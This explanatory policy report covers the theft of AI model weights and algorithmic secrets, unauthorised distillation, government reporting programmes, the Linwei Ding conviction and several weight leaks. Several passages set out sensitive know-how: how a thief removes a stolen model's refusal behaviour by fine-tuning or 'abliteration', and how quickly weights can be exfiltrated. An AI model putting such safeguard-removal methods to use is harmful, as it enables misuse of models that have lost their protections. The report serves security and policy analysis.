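# Government staff for detecting and analysing the theft of AI models and other AI intellectual property

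## What is theft of AI intellectual property, and why would a government assign staff to it?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a programme with "appropriate personnel dedicated to collecting and analyzing reports of AI-related IP theft". President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and such theft has since become the subject of an open dispute between the United States and China.

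Intellectual property (IP) is the inventions, written works, brand names and confidential business knowledge that the law allows a person or company to own. The owners of AI IP are mostly frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. A customer sends a question through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and gets an answer back, while the model stays on the server. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, pointed out that guarding any particular copy of such a model serves no purpose.

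### What a frontier developer owns

A language model is essentially a very large formula. Its fixed structure is called the architecture, and its billions of adjustable numbers are called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the formula produces nonsense. During training, the developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict the next word, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later rounds adjust the same weights using either problems with checkable solutions or people's ratings of the model's answers. The model's abilities result from the final values of its weights.

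The results of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research are therefore contained in one set of files. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models date from 2023, but training a model still costs far more than running a stolen copy. A thief who has copied the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage rules, which apply only on the developer's own servers. However, frontier weights run to terabytes, and a transfer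 that large is easier to notice than that of a stolen document.

Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished knowledge of how to build a model: training methods, code, recipes for preparing data, and designs for chips and computing clusters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, also at RAND, uses the somewhat narrower term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. The paper cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer that knows a good method before its rivals can therefore get the same result from far fewer chips.

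Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model that can run the same day. A stolen method produces nothing until someone with chips, data and capable engineers uses it, but they can then apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. A thief without the means to use a method could still sell it.

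Methods are also harder to secure than weights. Weights can stay on a few guarded machines, but methods exist in code, slides and the memories of the people who work with them, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The usual legal category for such information is the trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect.

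Developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND observed, they have less exclusive control over it than over the weights. But a rival could not easily learn elsewhere how to select, clean and mix the data, and that knowledge is an algorithmic secret.

The developer cannot hide the last asset and still do business, because each answer a model gives reveals something about what the model can do and, where the answer includes worked reasoning, how it gets there. One answer is of very little use to a competitor, but several million answers to well-chosen questions are enough to form a training set.

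### Three acts that share a name

Officials and journalists use phrases such as "AI theft" for acts that have different victims and leave different evidence.

The simplest form of AI intellectual property theft is taking AI assets, either model weights or algorithmic secrets. For example, an intruder might break into a developer's network and copy the weight files to a server abroad, or an engineer might upload design documents for the training system to a private account a month before joining a rival. In both cases, someone has copied material that the owner kept confidential, and an investigator can look for a file, a login or a person.

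Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends a large number of questions to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. It becomes contested when the strong model belongs to someone who forbids the practice, and it is unauthorised when the distiller breaks the provider's terms or gets round its access restrictions, such as by using false accounts or proxies. For example, a company in a country where the provider sells no access might buy several hundred subscriptions through a reseller, put millions of mathematics and programming problems to the model, and train its own model on the replies. The company may then have reproduced a good part of what the provider's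 model can do without copying any files or obtaining the weights.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of this kind of conduct in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies acknowledged that distillation in general is legitimate and useful, and called only the campaigns "malicious".

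Others use the language of theft less carefully. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes mass querying, and the secrets are answers that the models gave to paying accounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used the term in a similar way in April 2026, when it advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of "model extraction attacks", a security term for copying a model by questioning it, and would authorise sanctions on those responsible. Whether a court would call any of this theft is a separate and difficult question.

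In AI-enabled IP theft, by contrast, the offender uses AI as a tool to infringe the rights of people who may have nothing to do with AI. For example, a seller of fake handbags might use a text and image generator to fill an online marketplace with convincing listings. *Protecting IP in the AI Era* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, describes automatically generated listings of this kind. The victim is the handbag company rather than an AI developer, and the evidence is on the marketplace and in the parcels.

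A team assigned to protect AI developers would deal with stolen assets and unauthorised distillation. The handbag case is relevant to such a team because government programmes have drifted towards cases like it. The wording of the 2023 order allowed this. Biden introduced the programme as help for AI developers, but the same passage of the order also told officials to evaluate AI systems for violations of IP law, which makes developers potential suspects.

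The task went to the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center (IPR Center), which is led by Homeland Security Investigations and has long worked on counterfeits and piracy. The recent news on its page *Protecting Public Health and Safety* concerns counterfeit watches, unsafe medicines and illegal streams of World Cup matches. Its AI course, *Artificial Intelligence Training for Brand Protection Professionals*, teaches small and medium-sized firms how AI can help infringers and how brands can use it to defend themselves. *Artificial Intelligence & Intellectual Property Protection* (2025), a study the Center undertook with Michigan State University, lists trade secret theft among IP crimes, alongside counterfeiting and copyright and patent infringement, but focuses on how AI increases the volume and speed of infringement. The Center's public website may not reflect all of its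 casework, but it gives a fair idea of what the Center wants outsiders to bring to it, and a developer whose model weights had been stolen would find little relevant there.

### What it means to collect and analyse reports

The work starts when a victim notices something suspicious. For example, a developer might see that two hundred new accounts reached their usage limit within hours of opening and have been sending requests day and night since. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists both among the three agencies' warning signs. The developer can close the accounts on its own. If it also files a report with the times, payment details, network addresses and kinds of question asked, someone outside the company has data to analyse.

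An analyst then compares the report with others. Perhaps a second developer has described accounts with the same payment pattern, and a cloud company has reported a customer whose traffic switches from one model to another whenever it is blocked. The three reports may describe a single campaign, even though each looks like a minor nuisance on its own. The comparison can also clear innocent customers, such as a firm whose overnight software tests produce much the same traffic as a distiller. An analyst who has seen many such cases is more likely to recognise this than one company's abuse desk.

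In cases involving a stolen file or a departing engineer, the analyst instead examines server logs, access records, and the employee's travel and new employer, but uses the same method, checking whether the same intrusion tools or the same recruiter have turned up at another company.

The next step depends on the findings. A criminal investigator can seek a warrant, and a regulator can consider sanctions or trade restrictions. Other possible victims can search their own records for the same signs, which is often the most urgent use of a report because it may stop a theft still in progress. A report can in principle reach many organisations beyond the office that receives it. The IPR Center, for example, states in *About the Center* that it coordinates with 25 US and international agencies as well as private partners.

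Most of these steps require attribution, which means establishing who carried out a theft and for whom, with a stated level of confidence. Investigators can be much more confident about one than the other. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI without qualification as the companies behind the campaigns, but claim only that the Chinese government "likely" knew. Knowing of a campaign falls well short of ordering one, and a diplomat or prosecutor would have to treat the two differently.

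### The case for public staff

Companies already employ security teams, so there has to be a reason for the taxpayer to fund another one. Officials and researchers offer two.

One reason to assign government staff is that a single company sees only its own part of a campaign. The agencies say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers, platforms and routes so that none would see enough to raise the alarm. Moonshot AI, by their account, drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic could have seen the Claude traffic and OpenAI the GPT traffic, but neither could have seen the whole campaign. The agencies therefore ask model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to correlate what they observe.

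This is a good argument for combining the reports, but a weaker one for having civil servants do it, since companies could pool their observations among themselves. It also applies better to distillation than to weight theft, because an intrusion into one company leaves most of its traces on that company's own machines. A government can add information that no company has. An intelligence service may learn that a foreign laboratory is running a model it did not train, or that a new employee has undisclosed ties to a foreign state. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed threat intelligence and help with personnel vetting among the things those partnerships may include.

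The other reason is that the theft may harm people besides the owner. RAND wrote in 2024 that companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that the wider public also has a stake because future models may affect national security. The 2023 order had defined a class of such models as those that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. If such a model is stolen, its developer suffers a commercial loss but does not bear the harm from an attack that someone carries out with the copy. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security, and may prefer to keep quiet about a breach.

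Distilled models raise a similar worry. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers can strip the security protocols from the models they produce. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on the memo.

"National security" covers two separate claims here. The first is that there is a danger of misuse, which exists whoever the thief is, even a criminal gang. The second is that the United States could lose its lead, which the three agencies stress when they write of a threat to US technological leadership. This second claim depends on the thief being a strategic rival, and it will persuade only those who want the United States to stay ahead.

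In both cases, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that the spread of a technique that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from the spread of one that makes weapons easier to build. The loss of a technique that improves models generally usually hurts the company that invented it, but researchers disagree about whether it leaves society worse off. The public-interest argument is therefore strong for the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities and much weaker for a way to cut training costs. A government team would have to sort its reports accordingly. The drafters of the 2023 instruction seem to have recognised this, since they asked for reports of every AI-related theft but for investigations only of incidents with national security implications.

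## How does stealing a model differ from stealing other intellectual property?

US agencies' IP cases usually involve counterfeit goods, pirated media or trade secrets. A stolen model is most like a stolen trade secret, but the owner may be even less likely to notice the theft, and the thief can use the model much sooner.

Counterfeiters have to get their goods to a buyer. The FBI's *Intellectual Property Theft/Piracy*, a web page archived in 2021, describes an operation to stop fake airbags, brake pads and steering rods at ports of entry. Officers can open shipments, and the car maker can buy a fake and examine it.

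Film pirates ship no physical goods, but they need an audience, so they have to operate more or less in public. In July 2026, for example, the United States seized more than 1,000 internet domains to stop the illegal World Cup streams featured in the IPR Center's news. Seizing a domain cuts off its viewers, and few people want to watch a match the day after it is played.

The theft of chip designs is a typical trade-secret case. An engineer might copy the design files for a phone processor and take them to a competitor. The owner still has the files and may not notice the theft for months. But the competitor needs engineers who can work with the design and a factory that can make the chip. It then has to sell a product, which the owner can buy and take apart.

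A thief can use stolen model weights without a factory or customers. The owner's model keeps working, and the thief can run the copy in private indefinitely.

| | Model weights | Counterfeit goods | Pirated films | Chip designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything physical cross a border? | Not necessarily: the files can travel over a network or on a portable drive | Usually, in parcels and containers | No | Not at first, but the finished chips may |
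| Does the owner see a loss? | No: the original still works and the copy can stay private | Often: fakes appear on sale and customers complain | Usually: the pirate has to attract viewers | Not until a similar product appears |
| Does the thief need expertise? | Enough to run a large model on a server | Enough to make a passable imitation | Very little | Yes: chip engineers and a factory |
| How long does the value last? | Often months, until freely available models catch up | As long as the brand sells | Hours for a live match, years for a popular film | Typically a few years, until newer designs replace it |
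| Can anyone undo the harm? | Rarely: nobody can confirm that every copy is gone | Largely: officials can seize and destroy the goods | Partly: a site can close while copies still circulate | Partly: a court can stop sales, but engineers remember what they learned |

### How long the copying takes

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, also called weights, takes up about 1.05 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (one byte), so it fits on a portable drive. Sending those 8.4 trillion bits over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. At 16 bits per parameter, the file is twice as large and takes twice as long to send.

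| Connection speed | 8 bits per parameter (1.05 TB) | 16 bits per parameter (2.1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 47 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 19 days |

Eight bits per weight is a realistic figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. CAISI ran the 8-bit version, which seems to be the one Z.ai runs for its users. That version matched Z.ai's published scores on two tests, which suggests that the smaller format loses little quality. A thief who finds a 16-bit copy may therefore be able to shrink it to 8 bits before sending it.

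At the higher speeds, nobody outside the company can stop the copying in time. If a developer takes an hour to notice the transfer and another hour to confirm it before calling a government office, the copying will finish at about the time the developer reaches someone. Only an alarm on the developer's own network that cuts the connection is fast enough.

A report that arrives a few hours later can still help, because an intruder may send the files to a rented server first and collect them afterwards. If the cloud company freezes that server in time, the thief may never get them. A report that arrives within days lets other developers look for the same intruder on their own networks. After several weeks, copies may be in many places, and the report is mainly useful for identifying the thief.

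The owner can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying the 8-bit model takes almost ten days. If the theft were reported at the end of the second day, the thief would still have about four-fifths of the file left to copy, and a model missing most of its weights does not work.

A conversation can be enough to pass on an algorithmic secret, so a report will nearly always come after the loss. The urgency of the response then depends on how soon the recipient could start training models with the method.

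### What a thief can do with the weights alone

A thief can run a stolen model, and doing so is fairly routine. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on rented cloud servers with recent Nvidia chips. A thief who had the files would follow much the same steps. One of the chips CAISI used, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.05-terabyte model would just fit on a single server with eight of them. Training a model takes far more computing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, an AI security specialist at RAND, cited an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU years, meaning the work of thousands of such chips for a year.

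The thief can also remove the safeguards. A model on a developer's servers often has two layers of them. The outer layer is a set of separate programs that screen questions and answers, for example for requests about weapons. A thief who copies only the weights leaves those programs behind. The inner layer is the model's own tendency to refuse, which is part of the weights because the model learned it in training.

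A thief can remove that tendency by training the model on forbidden requests, each paired with a full answer, until it stops refusing. This is the ordinary training process with different examples, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. Another technique, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards withstand cleverly worded questions. The same applies to a stolen model.

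Other uses need more than the weights. A thief who wanted to sell access to millions of customers would need many chips. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia could compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. To build a better successor, the thief would need chips, engineers, training data and algorithmic secrets. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model. A thief who has only the weights therefore has limited means of improving on the model, while its developer will soon do so.

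### Are the methods worth more than the weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic secrets are more valuable strategically than any single model, because they carry over to later models.

One estimate is that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance every eight months, which means the same chips can do roughly three times as much each year. At that rate, if a company has 30,000 chips and methods a year behind the leader's, a complete set of the leader's methods would be worth about as much to it as another 60,000 chips. This matters most to a company that cannot buy the chips, for example because of US export controls.

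Timing strengthens the argument. *Lock Down the Labs*, a Situational Awareness essay on the security of AI companies, names both weights and algorithmic secrets as key assets. It argues that the secrets needed protection "starting yesterday", while the weights will matter most as AI approaches human-level ability. Models built in the next few years may still use a method that leaks today, even though today's weights will soon be out of date.

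Stolen weights, however, are ready to use, while a thief who takes methods must still train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reached competitive performance with unusually little computing power, partly through better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who had stolen DeepSeek's methods would have saved much of the research but, unlike someone who stole weights, would still have needed a large cluster and people able to operate it.

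The 60,000 chips are also an upper limit, because the threefold figure describes the combined effect of everything the field learned in a year, and a thief is likely to steal only some of it. The thief may get the rest anyway, through publications or independent discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a method's "shelf life", the time for which it gives its owner an edge, can range from a few weeks to several years.

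Whether the weights or the methods are worth more depends mostly on the thief. A rival developer with plenty of chips would usually gain more from the methods, since it already has a good model and wants its next one to be better. A criminal gang, or a state without an AI industry, could do little with a new way to train a trillion-parameter model but could use a finished one. The danger of misuse therefore comes mainly from stolen weights, while the danger that the United States will lose its lead comes at least as much from stolen methods.

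Some methods work on models that are already trained, and these are often cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a small team could use them to improve a freely available model without paying for a full training run.

Stolen weights can also help a thief acquire methods. Banerjee imagines a company whose unreleased internal model makes its AI research five times as fast. A rival that stole the model could speed up its own research in the same way if it had the chips for the experiments. He adds that a model trained on the company's internal documents might reveal trade secrets to anyone who queried it, though a reader of the post doubted that current models contain such material. Banerjee suspects that an attacker able to steal the weights would probably have taken many of the secrets as well.

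### How fast a stolen model loses its value

Nobody needs to steal a model that is no better than one they can download. Stolen weights are therefore worth more the further open-weight models trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap was six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the leading model.

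Other measurements suggest a wider gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested two months. CAISI used some unpublished tests, which developers cannot prepare a model for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable.

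If free models are six months behind a new model and a thief needs one month to get it running, a thief who copies it on the day of its release has five months in which it is better than any free model. A thief who copies it four months after release has one month, and one who copies it three months before release has eight. An unreleased model is therefore the most valuable target, and stealing a model that has been on sale for half a year may hardly be worth the effort. Banerjee raises the possibility that another government would pay over $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts they are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

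An average can hide large differences between skills, however. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured nearly equal scores, 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview 57%. Someone who could already use GLM-5.2 would therefore gain little help with science questions by stealing Mythos Preview, but much more help with breaking into computers.

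Estimates of the gap in hacking ability vary too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models to be four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. If makers of open-weight models catch up partly through unauthorised distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers without copying its weights, then better prevention by developers would widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable.

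The harm a stolen model can do does not decline in the same way as its value to the thief. The model remains as capable as on the day of the theft, but its advantage shrinks because other people get equally good models and defenders prepare. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models without the safeguards. A thief who misuses or publishes the weights shortens that time. AISI also warns that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a stolen copy that spreads would create the same risk. Customs officers can destroy a container of fake airbags, but nobody can delete every copy of a file that has spread to an unknown number of computers.

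A team that receives reports of theft could decide which to handle first by looking at the gap between the stolen model and those anyone can download. A stolen model that is new, unreleased or unusually good at something dangerous needs a response within hours. If an equally capable model is already available to download, the theft adds little to the danger, even when that danger is serious. For example, an attacker does not need to steal a model to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users have received the update. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this for roughly $1,000 per attack.

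### Where the contrast fails

Thieves get hold of AI assets in much the same ways as they have always got hold of other valuable information. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage as methods foreign competitors have used to obtain American scientific work, and none of these methods is specific to AI.

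Insiders are a problem for AI models as well as for other intellectual property. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security, who rated both human spying and weaknesses in a company's procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. Some insiders mean no harm and simply say too much at a conference or a party. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people who move between companies bring secrets with them all the time, and this is also true of chip designers.

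Poor access control is an equally familiar problem. An engineer who can open every folder can copy whatever is in them, whether model weights or processor layouts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, and the two lowest consist mostly of standard industry practice. The third adds measures that defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already use, such as screening new employees and dividing information into compartments. Only the top two levels include measures that are unusual for a private company, such as shielded buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel.

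Owners of conventional secrets also often discover a theft late, because copying any file leaves the original in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays among their measures for the fourth level, since whoever covers the absent person's job may notice irregularities. That would work as well in a chip company as in an AI laboratory.

An investigator with experience of trade-secret cases would already know how to handle much of a case in which an engineer leaves with confidential files. They might need help judging whether the engineer's new employer could use the files immediately or would first need a large computing cluster and a year of work.

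## Have model weights and AI trade secrets been stolen?

People have stolen AI trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of doing so, and his theft convictions still stand. There is much less evidence of stolen weights. Reuters reported in October 2026 that there were few known cases, and the best-documented ones are leaks from 2022 to 2024 of models that were small, old or already held by many people. No developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state took the weights of a leading closed model.

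A theft becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it, so there may be far more thefts than known cases. The evidence for the known cases also varies in strength. The strongest is a verdict that the judge has reviewed and upheld, followed by an owner's admission that it lost something. An accusation in a lawsuit is weaker, and an inference from what attackers could do is weaker still.

### Proved in court: Linwei Ding and Google

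Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that manages the chips in Google's AI data centres, so he had permission to read much of what he later took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He copied text from the files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

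Prosecutors grouped the stolen trade secrets into seven categories, none of which includes model weights. They cover Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines it builds from TPUs and purchased graphics chips (GPUs), the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. A recipient could not have used these algorithmic secrets without a large stock of chips or access to a chip factory.

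Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 eleven months later. At trial they described over 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, work close to his job at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan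 document that referred to experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

#### What exposed him

Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. A Google investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google let him keep his laptop and network access.

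Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He must therefore have done so after signing the statement.

Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to his building, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. Google collected his laptop on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and a week later obtained the contents of both accounts.

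The theft went unnoticed for just over nineteen months after the first upload, and for nearly eight months after the last upload to the first account. Google was careful by ordinary standards. The Justice Department said the company monitored certain data transfers, logged employees' uploads to file-sharing services, and had an alarm that would go off if someone's badge and network connection were in different places. Investigators found the record of the uploads in Google's own data once they had a reason to look at this employee.

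They got that reason from an event outside the company. Google's automatic monitoring would not have picked up Ding's pitch in Beijing, but anyone who knew where he worked would have seen its significance. The case therefore gives some support to the idea that outsiders could help a developer detect a theft. Their help would have been limited here, though, because Ding had already held most of the files for over six months when he gave the talk.

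#### The charges, the verdict and the appeals

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

The trial lasted eleven days. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence also argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google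 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but enough to support the verdict on theft. In the passage of the ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge asked what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. The government's evidence in the indictment is from later: a presentation citing Chinese AI policy from November 2023, and an application to a state-backed talent programme and a company memo about selling to government agencies from December 2023. Ding was seeking official support by then, but this does not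 establish what he knew or intended when he was taking the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also cover Google's losses of more than $189,000 and pay a fine. Mint reports that the fine was $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that it was $2,500.

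In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, received a longer sentence for a single count of trade secret theft. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

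On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned companies linked to Ding: Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms tied to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions mainly affect MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. But according to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a company affiliated with MiraclePlus seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if the money was never paid, but no court has examined this.

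China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and threatened unspecified measures in return. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) also reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Both appeals were still pending in the latest reports, from late October 2026. The courts have so far established that an insider stole Google's AI secrets while building a business in China, but not that he did it for the Chinese state or that anyone in China used the files.

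### Leaks of weights that became public

The three clearest cases of owners losing control of model weights come from the early years of the current AI industry. All three are known because whoever had the files published them.

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures. The company's source code and the weights of its image models soon appeared on public file-sharing networks, and NovelAI acknowledged the breach within about a day. Its main image model was a version of Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, that NovelAI had trained further on anime-style art. Hobbyists were running the leaked model on home computers almost immediately, and many later amateur models incorporated its weights. This is the closest publicly known case to a straightforward weight theft, in which an outsider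 breaks in and takes a commercial model. However, the target was a start-up, and its model was only a few gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

Meta announced its first Llama language model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the forum 4chan. Nobody had to break into Meta, since any approved recipient could have shared the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect, and within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

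The third leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. He said the copy was compressed and watermarked with a hidden mark identifying its origin. Mistral did not insist on its removal, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

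Two of these three leaks probably began with someone outside the developer who had legitimate access. A frontier developer that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids much of this risk, although cloud companies and business partners may still hold copies. Each leak also did only modest harm. NovelAI lost a commercial advantage, Meta lost control over a model whose successor it gave away, and Mistral lost a model it had already replaced. None of the three models had the dangerous abilities that worry governments today.

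### Accusations between American developers

AI companies have also sued each other, alleging theft. These lawsuits are much weaker evidence than the Ding verdict, because a company can file a complaint without proving its claims and may have other motives for suing a rival.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop shortly after selling about $7 million of company stock. Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, issued a temporary order that kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to secure its files. A judge can issue such an order on early evidence to prevent possible harm, so the order does not establish whether Li stole anything.

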